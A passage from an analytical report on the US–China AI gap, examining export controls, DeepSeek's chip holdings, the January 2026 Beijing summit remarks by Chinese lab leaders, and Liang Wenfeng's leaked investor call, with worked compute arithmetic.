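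This is a more precise version of Lee's claim that following is easier. It also means R1 is weak evidence about what a Chinese laboratory could do if it wanted to lead. The participants put the American lead at three to nine months, and less in some areas. Outsiders had previously assumed it was two years.

### Whether the controls had failed

American commentators were less united. Three days after the meeting, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers who can't buy more chips have to find better methods. Wu (2025) soon made a similar argument in *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, an article in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin, saying that DeepSeek's low-cost training had broken the blockade on high-end computing power.

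The controls certainly influenced how DeepSeek's engineers spent their time. Their methods suit chips with slow links so well that Allen takes them as a sign that DeepSeek really did train on H800s. But this doesn't show that the shortage made DeepSeek better off, since its engineers could have spent the time on something other than working around slow links. The Wire China objects that if having little compute led to better research, start-ups with hardly any chips would be leading the field. Heim and Huang suspect that DeepSeek needed a lot of chips to find its efficient methods, because it had to find them by trial and error. Liang, who was in the best position to know, also called the chip bans the problem.

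A better argument that the controls failed is that their first version didn't keep good chips out of China. Government sources told Allen that officials had expected Chinese buyers to be limited to the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would take years to design anything better within the rules. Nvidia made the A800 by blowing tiny fuses on finished A100s. Officials understood the problem by December 2022, but the government took another ten months to close the loophole. Nvidia's sales to China in the year to October 2023 were more than $9 billion. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek bought most of the chips it trained on while they were still legal. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule failed, but it doesn't show much about whether the stricter rules that followed work.

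Defenders of the controls also argued that better methods help whoever has more chips too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) made this argument before DeepSeek was famous. It uses the term "access effect" for what happens when more efficient training lets a laboratory with few chips reach a level it could not reach before. A laboratory with many chips can use the same methods to go further than before, which the paper calls the "performance effect".

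Suppose, to use Amodei's made-up numbers, that a $10 million model solves 40% of a set of programming tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points, a method that doubles efficiency would add 6 points for anyone who uses it.

| Who uses the better method | Follower, $10 million | Leader, $100 million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
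| Nobody | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Only the follower | 46% | 60% | 14 points |
| Both | 46% | 66% | 20 points |

Better methods narrow the gap only if the leader doesn't have them. To make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, the follower would need methods ten times as efficient as the leader's and would have to keep them secret. DeepSeek published its methods, and Liang had said in 2024 that it would stay open source.

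Amodei favours strict controls and competes with DeepSeek, but the arithmetic is still correct. However, it rests on two assumptions that may be wrong. One is that the leader gains as much as the follower. Allen reports that American companies already knew some of DeepSeek's tricks and had kept quiet about them. If so, those tricks helped DeepSeek catch up without giving the Americans anything new. The Shixiang group also warned that methods that work on 2,000 chips may not work on 10,000. The other assumption is that customers care about the extra points. If 46% is good enough for most of them, as Lee's comparison with Android phones implies, the follower can win much of the market while staying 20 points behind.

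DeepSeek's own engineers have shown that efficient methods can't fully make up for slower hardware. Zhao and colleagues, including Liang, calculated that V3 could produce at most 67 tokens a second for each user with the kind of links between chips that DeepSeek used, and about 1,200 with the much faster links in one of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell systems. Both figures are theoretical maximums. At those speeds, a reasoning model that writes 30,000 tokens before it answers would take seven and a half minutes on the slower links and 25 seconds on the faster ones.

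In the months after R1, DeepSeek kept improving its existing model. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) counts six DeepSeek models with V3's design and 671 billion parameters by the middle of 2025, including new versions of V3 in March and R1 in May. This may have been a sensible choice, since reinforcement learning was still bringing large gains for little money, but a laboratory short of chips would have done the same. By 2026 Liang, who once had no plans to raise money, was meeting investors and telling them that the US was still one to two years ahead.

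## The January 2026 Beijing summit: a 20% chance of leading

On 10 January 2026, almost a year after DeepSeek released R1, several of the people behind China's best-known models met in Beijing for the AGI-Next summit. Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted it, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), which translates about half of a 40-page transcript. Tang Jie of Zhipu, Lin Junyang of Alibaba and Moonshot AI founder Yang Zhilin gave talks. Tang and Lin then joined a panel with Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who took part remotely, and Yang Qiang, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. DeepSeek sent nobody, apparently because it was busy with a new model.

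The moderator, Li Guangmi, closed the panel by asking how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and what would have to change first. Someone can believe the lag is short and still think China has little chance of leading, because a laboratory can stay close behind without ever overtaking. The period Li asked about runs from January 2029 to January 2031, so nobody can check the answers yet.

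The speakers had reasons to sound optimistic and reasons to sound pessimistic. Zhipu and MiniMax had just raised $560 million and $620 million by selling shares in Hong Kong, according to Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Tang therefore had new shareholders to impress, which makes his gloomy remarks more believable. But Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) mentions an analyst who suspected the speakers of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200, which would have given them a reason to stress the chip shortage. President Trump had agreed to the sales a month earlier, but the Chinese government had not.

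### Tang Jie's widening gap

In his talk, Tang showed a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which almost all of the top five open models were Chinese. He warned the audience not to enjoy it too much. Some people might think China had overtaken the US, he said, but the gap "might still be widening", because most American models are closed.

Translations differ on how far he went and why. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), he says only that the gap may not have narrowed. In eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), which relays the South China Morning Post, he says the gap may be widening because the US has many unreleased models. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, whereas they can pay to use and test a closed one even though they can't download it.

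If Tang meant closed models, his point is that China can fill a ranking of open models even though several closed American models beat every model on it. This is easy to test by giving the best Chinese and American models, open or closed, the same new questions and repeating the exercise every few months.

If he meant unreleased models, the test can't be run until they come out, and the argument is also incomplete. Unreleased models make the lag longer than it looks, but they make it grow only if American companies hold their models back for longer than they used to. In the earlier example, a four-month wait turned a visible lag of six months into a true lag of ten. If the wait rose to seven months, the true lag would rise to 13. With a constant wait, the difference in ability would widen only if the whole field sped up.

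To settle this, we would need the dates on which each American and Chinese laboratory began using each model internally, and Tang gave none. A rougher check is whether the American models released later in 2026 pulled away from the Chinese ones, since some of those American models were probably already in the laboratories when he spoke. Kimi K3's results in July suggest that the gap was not widening fast. The outlook was worse by 27 November, when Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months is still only the top of the range that Kai-Fu Lee gave in September 2024.

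### How customers crowd out research

Lin's argument was about compute. He said American compute might exceed "ours" by one to two orders of magnitude, or 10 to 100 times. By "ours" he could have meant Alibaba's compute or China's, and he cited no chip count. He was more bothered by how each side used its chips. He said OpenAI and others were putting a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while Alibaba used the vast majority of its compute for "delivery", meaning serving existing customers.

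The difference in compute for research depends on these shares:

research ratio = total ratio × (American share left for research ÷ Chinese share left for research)

If an American company has 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses 60% of them to serve customers, the low end of the range that Heim and Huang gave for AI companies before reasoning models, it has 40,000 left. If a Chinese company has 10,000 and uses 80% of them to serve customers, it has 2,000 left. The American company then has 10 times as much compute in total but 20 times as much for research, which here includes training the next model. The table shows the results for other shares.

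| Share of Chinese chips serving customers | Chinese chips left | US advantage if the American company spends 60% on customers | US advantage if it spends 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4,000 | 10 times | 5 times |
| 80% | 2,000 | 20 times | 10 times |
| 90% | 1,000 | 40 times | 20 times |

If both companies use 80% of their chips to serve customers, the gap in remaining chips is still tenfold. Lin's argument therefore holds only if OpenAI uses a smaller share for customers than Alibaba does. He was well placed to know Alibaba's share, but he could only guess at OpenAI's. If he was right about both, and "vast majority" means 90%, the Chinese company would have 1,000 chips left. The training run from the earlier example, which needs 174,000 chip-days, would occupy all of them for 174 days, leaving none for experiments.

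Lin's talk included a small example of how scarce compute affects research. His team didn't have enough to run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it built one with 1.8 billion for trying out ideas. With the same amount of text, the smaller model takes about a quarter of the compute, so the team could run four experiments instead of one. But some ideas work on a small model and fail on a large one, so a laboratory without enough compute for the larger test can't be sure its results will carry over.

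Even a company that can buy more chips may have fewer left for research if customer demand grows faster than its supply. Suppose the Chinese company, with 8,000 of its 10,000 chips serving customers, adds 5,000 more in a year. If demand rises by 75%, customers will need 14,000 of the 15,000 chips. Research will have half as many chips as before, although the company owns 50% more. An American company could buy more chips, but a Chinese one may find none for sale. 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, reported that in July 2026 Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president of the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads, was still describing computing power as in short supply, though as a chip seller he had no reason to play down demand.

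Lin may have been complaining about chips or about money, depending partly on the translation. In the Reuters report carried by GDN Online, he says Alibaba is "relatively strapped for cash", which would support Lee's view that money is the main limit. ChinaTalk has "relatively constrained" and Liu has "relatively stretched thin", which fit better because the rest of the sentence is about computing power. No speaker names the export controls in ChinaTalk's or Geopolitechs' version of the panel, but The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* lists them among the obstacles executives cited at the conference.

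Alibaba is also unusual because Lin's team supplies Alibaba Cloud, whose customers want many kinds of models, so delivery probably takes a bigger share of computing power there than at a laboratory like DeepSeek. Universities have hardly any customers to serve. Tang said that Chinese companies used to have 10,000 chips when a university had one or none, and that the difference might now be only tenfold. If he is right, some research can continue in China no matter how busy Alibaba is with customers, though a university with 1,000 chips still can't train a frontier model at a competitive speed.

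Customers also pay for the chips and show a company where its models fail. Yao pointed out that a company with 100,000 employees can collect data from its own engineers' work, while a start-up such as Anthropic has to buy much of its data from a handful of suppliers. Some of the compute that Lin counted as delivery may therefore help improve the next model.

Tang, who spoke last on the panel, acknowledged that China was behind in research, especially in company laboratories, but did not estimate its chance of leading. In response to Lin's complaint, he said the government might be able to help by giving people like Lin more time for new ideas and less delivery work. He also put his hopes in persistence and in researchers born since 1990, whom he considered far better than his own generation and more willing to take risks. None of this would increase the supply of chips, unless he had the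 H200 approvals in mind.

### The 20% estimate

Lin called Li's question dangerous, because a speaker at such an event isn't supposed to be negative about everything. He talked about compute and risk-taking, and concluded that the chance was real but not very large. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20%, which he called "already very optimistic" given the history. Geopolitechs also reports 20%, and Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) reports "about 20%".

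Many news reports said "less than 20%" instead, including The Decoder and the South China Morning Post article that OODA Loop's *China AI has 'less than 20%' chance to exceed US* reproduces in part. This may not be a mistake. Liu quotes Lin as saying "Below 20 percent" and then adding that 20% was very optimistic, so people may have heard or translated the original Chinese differently. Someone who calls 20% very optimistic probably expects a bit less. The press version misleads only readers who take it to mean something like 5%.

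Other changes in the retelling matter more. Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says Lin estimated the odds that a Chinese company leapfrogs OpenAI or Anthropic "through fundamental breakthroughs", but Li's question wasn't limited to breakthroughs. A Chinese company could also take the lead by using known methods better, or because the American leaders stumbled, so the chance of leading by any route is at least as high as the chance of leading through a breakthrough. eWeek attributes the estimate to researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups together, but it was Lin's alone.

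The 20% is best treated as one well-informed person's guess, made on the spot. It covers all Chinese companies together, so if five of them shared it equally, each would have a 4% chance. When Li asked whether the growing gap in compute frightened him, Lin said that nobody in the field could let themselves be afraid, and that he would accept not having the strongest model if his was useful enough to people.

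### Yao Shunyu's conditions

Yao thought the probability was "quite high". Whenever someone makes a discovery, he said, Chinese teams reproduce it very quickly and often do better in particular areas, as they had in manufacturing and electric cars. He was confident that within a few months or so they could work out a proven method of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. This was the closest anyone on the panel came to estimating the lag, and it is in line with Lee's figures.

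His optimism came with conditions, and the hardest to meet is probably lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon. Yao said China had strong advantages in electricity and infrastructure, but would need to make more advanced chips if compute became the bottleneck. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and China has none that are domestically produced, according to eWeek. GDN Online reports that a Chinese prototype had not yet produced a working chip and might not do so until 2030. That is at least a year into the period Li asked about, and too late for the machine to fill data centres by January 2031. Yao's optimism would be hard to defend if it depended on this condition alone.

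He also wanted a better software ecosystem, meaning the tools programmers need to get good performance from a chip. Engineers have built their tools around Nvidia's products for many years, so a Chinese chip with the same rated speed may do less useful work until someone rewrites and tunes the code for it.

Yao's next condition was a stronger market among businesses. He asked the audience to imagine an employee who earns $200,000 a year and has ten tasks a day. The best model, at $200 a month, can do eight or nine of them, and a weaker one, at $20 or $50 a month, can do five or six. The employee doesn't know in advance which tasks the weaker model will get wrong, so someone has to check them all. If the ten tasks are equally valuable, the three extra ones are worth about $60,000 a year, while the best model costs at most $2,160 a year more. Yao therefore expected business customers to care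 increasingly about the difference between the best models and the rest.

This is a problem for Lee's comparison with Android phones, which assumes that most buyers will settle for something nearly as good. Ordinary consumers may well settle, since Yao said most of them, especially in China, use AI as a better search engine and can't feel the improvements. But if companies pay a large premium for the best model, a laboratory six months behind could miss much of the revenue that pays for its next model.

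Yao thought Chinese laboratories would struggle to earn that premium at home, because Chinese customers are less willing to pay than American ones. Lower Chinese salaries, which the investor Jun Xu blamed, can't be the whole reason, since the three extra tasks would still be worth $12,000 for an employee on $40,000, more than five times the extra fee. Habit probably matters too. Jenny Xiao, a partner at the venture capital firm Leonis Capital, told Liu that neither consumers nor companies in China pay for software. Yao noted that many Chinese teams therefore look for customers abroad.

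He considered attitudes to risk more important than any of this. He thought many talented people in China would improve on something that others had shown to work, but far fewer would spend years on long-term memory or continual learning (models that keep learning after training), where nobody knows whether success is possible. He also thought Chinese laboratories cared too much about benchmark rankings, and named DeepSeek as an exception. Time might explain part of the difference, since by his account OpenAI started on this work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023.

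Liang Wenfeng had said much the same about confidence in 2024, but Lin's argument suggests that some of this caution is sensible. Suppose a risky idea needs 50 experiments of the size in the earlier example, or 87,000 chip-days. A laboratory with 1,000 chips for research would need all of them for 87 days, while one with 40,000 would need just over two days. More chips would therefore reduce the research time lost when an idea fails, which would make risks easier to take even if nobody's attitude changed.

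Earlier in the panel, Li had asked Yao which company was most likely to lead if a new paradigm, a fundamentally new way of building AI, appeared in 2027. Yao chose OpenAI, his former employer. The two answers can both be true, because OpenAI could be the most likely single company while the Chinese companies together still had a good chance. But they suggest that he expected any Chinese lead to come from perfecting existing methods, unless China's researchers became bolder.

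Yang Qiang was hopeful too, mostly about consumer products. He compared AI with the internet, which began in the United States before China caught up and produced world-leading applications such as WeChat. He expected Chinese consumer AI to flourish in the same way and business products to follow quickly. He suggested the American company Palantir, which adapts general technology to each customer's needs, as a model for the business products.

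By June, experts already put China ahead in everyday apps, Shen (2026) reported in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*. If Yao is right that ordinary users can't feel the difference between strong models, Chinese companies can win in consumer products without having the best model. That would support Yang's forecast, but it wouldn't make a Chinese company the most advanced in the world. Serving hundreds of millions of new users could even make that harder, because it would take chips that might otherwise go to research.

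### Joint design and the chip Alibaba missed

Lin did see one advantage in being short of chips. He asked whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor, and suggested that rich laboratories waste chips on useless training runs. A poor laboratory has to design its algorithms together with the systems that run them, which a rich one has little incentive to do. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, designed V3 around the H800's slow chip-to-chip links.

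Lin wanted to go further and design the next model and the next chip together. A general-purpose chip has to run whatever software its customers use. If designers know which calculations a model will need, they can build the chip around those and leave out much of the rest, but they need to know the calculations years in advance.

Alibaba had a chance to try this in 2021. A new chip took three years to produce, so its chip team asked Lin whether models would still be multimodal (able to handle images or sound as well as text) in three years, and whether they would still use the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Lin replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. Neither side understood the other's work, and nothing came of it. In 2026 Lin was still at Alibaba, and models were still multimodal Transformers. He told the audience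 he deeply regretted not pushing harder.

Rich laboratories seem keener on joint design than Lin assumed. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, whose firm estimated DeepSeek's chip stock, argues that the biggest gains in AI come from improving the model, the low-level code and the chip together. He says successive doublings can produce a hundredfold gain. That would take about seven doublings and would offset even the top of Lin's range for the American advantage in compute. But rich American companies can do this too, and Google has designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, for years. A Chinese laboratory would gain ground only by doing it better or sooner.

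A chip design also has to be manufactured. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told Liu that Chinese AI companies' problem with domestic chips is that "they can't get the volume". A better design would get more work out of each chip, which helps a lot when Chinese factories can't produce many.

If a chip still takes three years, one Alibaba started on the day of the summit would arrive in January 2029, just as Li's period begins. The chip team would need a forecast of what models will look like by then, and the panel couldn't agree on how soon they would change. Yao expected gradual progress, but Tang was sure a new paradigm would appear within the year. If it replaced the Transformer, a chip designed around Transformers could be out of date two years before it was ready.

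## Liang Wenfeng's 2026 investor meeting: one to two years behind on a twentieth of the compute

In May 2026, while DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time, Liang Wenfeng spent nearly four hours on a video call with investors. A transcript circulated on the Chinese internet two months later. It is the most detailed account any head of a Chinese laboratory has given of the lab's chips, but DeepSeek has never confirmed the text.

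### Where the transcript came from

姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋*, closely examined the transcript, a 42-page PDF. According to the PDF's notes, the recording dates from 20 May and lasts three hours and 44 minutes, and someone compiled the text on 16 July. Software transcribed the speech, and an AI tidied it up without marking who was speaking. The compiler warned that some names and numbers might be wrong. 姚 couldn't find the audio, and pointed out that a text that fits Liang's public image so well is easy to believe and to fake.

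The financial site Gelonghui published a full version with the speakers labelled, so an editor must have worked out from context who was talking. It contains obvious mistakes. It quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek couldn't afford to "call" the largest models even with all its new money. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026), a report for China's National Business Daily, has "train" instead, which makes more sense. The Gelonghui version also gives a planned model 150 billion active parameters in one phrase and 156 billion in the next.

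Even so, the transcript is probably genuine. An institution that had invested in DeepSeek told 李 and 温 that the meeting took place in May and that the content was authentic. TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026), published two days after the call and long before the leak, reports that Liang told investors research matters more to him than commercial success. This matches the transcript but doesn't confirm the numbers. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports that the Chinese business outlet Yicai saw minutes of the meeting with the same main figures. The minutes may come from the same recording, so they aren't necessarily independent evidence.

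On 25 July, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round. Its unnamed sources said Liang's frustration over the online reports was part of the reason. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript by then. Liang is unlikely to have suspended a deal worth at least 10 billion yuan over remarks unrelated to anything he had said, although an inaccurate account of his remarks could have annoyed him.

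He also seems to have believed he was speaking in private. Before the questions, the host asked the investors not to pass on sensitive numbers, particularly chip counts. That makes the remarks more candid than anything at the January summit, but Liang was still asking investors for money.

### Between six months and two years

One investor asked how long China's hardware shortage would hold back its AI. In Gelonghui's text of the answer, Liang gives five estimates of the lag in a row. He first says China was 12 months behind the US, or 12 to 18 months, or 6 to 12 months. He then says that, put simply, it was two years behind and had done the work with a twentieth of American compute. Finally, he restates this as a "narrative" of being one to two years behind on a twentieth of the compute.

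News outlets quoted different parts of this answer. Zhang and 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) reported 12 to 18 months. Li's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (2026) reported six to 18 months, with "up to 18 months" in the headline. Read alone, each article makes Liang's answer seem more precise than it was.

Of Liang's five estimates of how far China is behind, one to two years is probably the best to use, because he ended with it and used it as the starting point for his targets. But he was clearly thinking aloud, and about a year fits four of the five. Only his estimate of 6 to 12 months overlaps with Kai-Fu Lee's usual estimate of six to nine months. Liang spoke two months before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so people who read the leak in July were comparing his estimate with a model he had not taken into account.

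It also isn't clear whom Liang means by "we" in this answer. Zhang thinks he means DeepSeek, and Li thinks he means China's AI industry. The investor had asked about China, which favours Li's reading. Either way, a twentieth is within Lin Junyang's range of a tenth to a hundredth.

### DeepSeek's 20,000 chips

According to the transcript, DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-equivalents" in May, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. Liang presumably meant H100s, or the equally fast H800s or H200s. If he meant H20s, the total would be only about 3,000 H100-equivalents, but he called the expansion very aggressive, which would be odd for so small a total.

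If most of the 20,000 were new, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 at the start of the spring. This helps settle the old argument about how many chips it had when it released R1, which SemiAnalysis put at about 28,000 H100-equivalents and the Shixiang group at about 6,000. Liang's figure fits the lower estimate much better, because the higher one would mean DeepSeek had lost most of its chips in a year.

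Liang might have left some chips out of his count, but he had little reason to hide them from investors, since he tells them in the transcript that DeepSeek can buy some "noncompliant" chips. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also mentions this remark.

DeepSeek built the models behind Liang's estimate of the lag before the April and May chips arrived, with perhaps half as much compute as it owned on the day of the call. Those chips could only affect models from later in 2026.

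Liang told the investors that he wanted far more chips and would buy every one he could get at a reasonable price, nearly all of them Nvidia's, paying something extra if necessary. DeepSeek prices its service so that a new machine pays for itself in ten months, so he saw no sense in leaving the money in a bank at 2%. He said he would ideally spend all of it within six months, but he didn't expect to manage that. He thought the purchasing department would have done extremely well if DeepSeek spent 20 billion yuan in 2026.

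The funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan, or $7.4 billion, according to Zhang, and Liang put in 20 billion himself. Liang expected most of the money to be unspent at the end of the year because he couldn't find enough chips to buy. This is strong evidence against Lee's view that money holds Chinese laboratories back more than chips do, at least for DeepSeek. Lee could still be right about start-ups that can't raise as much.

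### What an 800-billion-parameter model would take

In the transcript, Liang puts the largest model in the world at about 800 billion active parameters and the largest Chinese ones at tens of billions, which he calls a difference of one order of magnitude. He didn't explain how he knew the American figure, and the leading American companies keep the sizes of their models secret, so it is an informed guess. The Chinese figure is easier to believe because many Chinese models have open weights.

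Liang said that training a model as large as the American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which belong to the restricted Blackwell generation, or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. A GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so 50,000 of them would equal about 125,000 H100s, more than six times all the computing power DeepSeek owned.

The rule of thumb for training costs suggests that his chip count is about right. Suppose the model learns from 50 trillion tokens:

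6 × 800 billion × 50 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁶ calculations

At the H100 speed assumed in the earlier example, 50,000 GB300s would finish in 56 days. DeepSeek's 20,000 H100-equivalents would need 347 days, with none left over to serve users or run experiments.

Liang stressed that the figure of 50,000 chips covered only training, not research. Before a big run, a laboratory has to make hundreds of choices, such as which texts to include and in what proportions, how to arrange the model's experts, and how strongly each batch of text should change the model. It can't compare the options at full size, so it tests them on smaller models of several sizes, and these tests have to be bigger when the final model is bigger.

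The table shows what this means for a laboratory with 20,000 H100-equivalents that runs 100 tests before its final run, each using a hundredth of the final run's compute. The amounts of text are assumptions.

| Final model | Final run alone | Final run plus 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 9 days | 17 days |
| 150 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 39 days | 78 days |
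| 800 billion active parameters, 50 trillion tokens | 347 days | 694 days |

In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek could force through a final run of that size, but without enough research beforehand. It would have to guess at most of the choices, then use a year of compute to find out whether it had guessed right. If one important guess was wrong, the model might be worse than a carefully tested one a fifth of the size. If DeepSeek ran the tests first, the model would not be ready for nearly two years.

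He also said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train such a model even if it spent all 50 billion yuan, which seems to conflict with the idea that it could force the run through. That is a million yuan, or $148,000, for each of 50,000 chips. An American company probably pays well under $100,000 for a GB300, including its share of the servers and networking. So the claim looks wrong at American prices, but DeepSeek can't get those prices, and the money also has to cover the chips for research. Liang was probably speaking loosely.

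Running the finished model would also be a problem, because each token would take 16 times as much calculation as with a model of 50 billion active parameters. The invented laboratory with 300 million answers a day would need about 56,000 chips to serve its users, up from nearly 3,500. Liang said that even if DeepSeek could get enough chips to train the model, it couldn't afford to use it. One of the investors said an 800-billion model was too expensive to offer widely even in the US.

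DeepSeek's plan was more modest. Liang said the company had or had ordered enough chips for more experiments with tens of billions of active parameters, where there was still a lot to learn. After that he wanted to move to about 150 billion, and perhaps later to 200 or 250 billion. He hoped to start training the 150-billion model by the end of 2026, and otherwise expected to do it in 2027. This seems realistic based on the table, since the tests and the final run would take 78 days with the May stock and more chips were coming.

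Liang was confident that a bigger model would be better. He told the investors that when people in Silicon Valley said making models bigger no longer brought worthwhile gains, this applied only to Silicon Valley, and that China had never built models big enough to find out. DeepSeek chose the size of its models according to what its chips could train, and he had seen no sign that this size was the best one.

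### Whether every gap comes from compute

"The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," Liang said, in Zhang's translation. He attributed all the visible differences in talent, models and applications to compute.

Liang argued that China's apparent shortage of AI talent results from its shortage of chips. In his account, many AI researchers in the US are Chinese, and who went abroad and who stayed was more or less random, so neither group is cleverer. But researchers learn by running experiments, and those in China have fewer chips to run them on, so after a few years they have less experience.

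This is quite a change from July 2024, when Liang blamed the gap on imitation and a lack of confidence at rich Chinese companies. He called the chip bans a problem then too, but not the whole explanation. DeepSeek's success may have changed his mind, since V3 and R1 showed that a Chinese team could do original work. Other Chinese laboratories may still have the problem he described. He was also talking to investors, and a shortage of chips is the one weakness their money might fix.

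Several of his other remarks on the same call don't fit the claim. The clearest case is data labelling, in which people write or grade examples for a model to learn from. Liang considered it the key to better agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it. At first he blamed money, because high-quality labelling costs as much in China as in America and DeepSeek couldn't pay for as much of it as American labs could.

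Later an investor asked whether DeepSeek would spend more on this after the funding round, and Liang gave a different explanation. He said the real bottleneck was time, not money or chips, because Chinese laboratories had started only about half a year earlier and were already expanding as fast as they could. The Low Down, a newsletter that translated parts of the session into English, reports the same answer. Liang expected Chinese laboratories to be handling this fairly well within a year.

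The American lead in labelling may itself come partly from compute, if American companies started earlier because they had more money and more chips. Liang mentioned all three advantages together, so he may have seen it that way. Even so, compute would explain only why China started late, and a shipment of 100,000 chips would not produce the missing examples any sooner.

He also complained that China had too many companies building large models. He counted perhaps three in the US, while in China many companies were doing the same work, each with a small share of the resources. Suppose ten Chinese laboratories have 20,000 chips each. If four laboratories shared those chips instead, each would have 50,000, without China importing any more. Liang expected the field to shrink eventually to perhaps two large companies and two small ones.

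Each Chinese laboratory may still be short of compute, but this remark implies that export controls are only part of the reason. His admission that Chinese companies invest much less capital than American ones, which is also Lee's argument, implies the same. How much a merger would help depends on how much work the laboratories duplicate. Lee thinks they gain a lot from examining each other's open models, and four laboratories would try fewer different ideas than ten.

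Research on new ideas is another exception. Liang thought the next big step would be continual learning, which would let a model learn a job over a couple of months, as a new employee does. He said nobody had found a method that worked, and that looking for one took ideas but very few chips. He called it a lucky dip that anyone could try. If he is right, a Chinese team has as good a chance of finding the method as an American team with 20 times its compute.

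Liang's remark sounds too optimistic. Coming up with an idea takes little compute, but a laboratory still has to show that it works in a large model, and Lin's team at Alibaba was short of chips for that kind of test. The remark is most convincing for the earliest stage of research, when people are still discussing ideas.

Liang told the investors that demand, not compute, would limit how much DeepSeek could earn from business customers with current technology. This contradicts the claim that differences in applications come from compute, unless he meant that stronger models would create the demand.

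Most surprisingly, Liang said that keeping the team together was DeepSeek's only core interest, and that if nobody left, it would certainly reach AGI. He did not see money and resources as a problem, because a shortage could delay the work by a year or so but couldn't stop it. This is consistent with his claim about compute if compute determines how soon a laboratory reaches its goal and staff determine whether it reaches it at all. On this reading, the compute claim is about the length of the lag and is much more plausible than the version that made the headlines. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026), for example, describes compute as the one thing keeping the top Chinese laboratories from catching up.

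### Parity in agents

Liang's most optimistic forecast is also the hardest to interpret. In Gelonghui's text, he says China should be about level with foreign countries in "AI" in one or two years, and that Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones as early as 2026. He adds that this still wouldn't be AGI. "AI" is probably a mishearing of "agent". He had just been asked about AGI, he described agents elsewhere as the current stage of AI, and he said the present way of doing things was not very difficult.

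Other garbled words obscure the names of the models he was comparing DeepSeek with. An investor asked about catching up with the "Office" level and the "MILES" or "MIS" level, and Liang answered that the first was a fairly certain target while the second was only a goal. The Low Down explains "MILES" as DeepSeek's own training software, but that doesn't make sense in a question about what DeepSeek has to catch up with. The words were most likely Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's models. That would fit his remark that DeepSeek was still far behind one large model that its maker had not released to the public, and that matching it would take a bigger model of perhaps 150 billion active parameters.

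On this reading, he was fairly sure of matching the American models on sale in May 2026, and much less sure of matching the best model in existence. But if DeepSeek takes until May 2027 to match the models on sale in May 2026, it will still be a year behind, which is where he said it already was. His forecast implies that the gap will close only if he meant matching what American agents can do in May 2027. The transcript is ambiguous. His statement that China would be "about level" suggests he meant the 2027 agents, while the discussion of Opus and Mythos suggests he meant the 2026 models.

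The stronger version has some basis. Liang thought agents depended mostly on labelled data, which Chinese laboratories could collect in a year. If American companies were getting diminishing returns from the same method, a follower could draw level. But that would require American companies to reach a limit first, and Liang said he could see no ceiling for language models in either country.

### A lag of three to six months

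Liang's other target was to rewrite the "narrative" of being one to two years behind on a twentieth of the compute. He wanted to cut the lag to six months and then to three months, using "a fraction" of American compute. The Chinese phrase means one part in several, so something like a third or a fifth. Zhang reports that DeepSeek would pursue this target despite its limited access to chips, but in the fuller text the plan includes getting a much larger share of compute.

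A rough calculation shows why he would need it. Liang told the investors that being behind has one advantage, which is that it leaves more time to find clever methods. If the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls fourfold a year, as Dario Amodei guessed in 2025, a laboratory with less compute can wait until the model is cheap enough:

lag in years = log(compute shortage ÷ efficiency advantage) ÷ log(4)

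The compute shortage is how many times more compute the American laboratory used for its model. The efficiency advantage is how much more the Chinese laboratory gets out of each chip than others do at the same date. With a twentieth of the compute and no efficiency advantage, the lag is log(20) ÷ log(4), or just over two years, which happens to be the longest of Liang's five estimates. With the same compute but methods 2.5 times as efficient, the lag would be 18 months.

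| Share of American compute | Lag with equally good methods | Lag with methods 2.5 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 months | 18 months |
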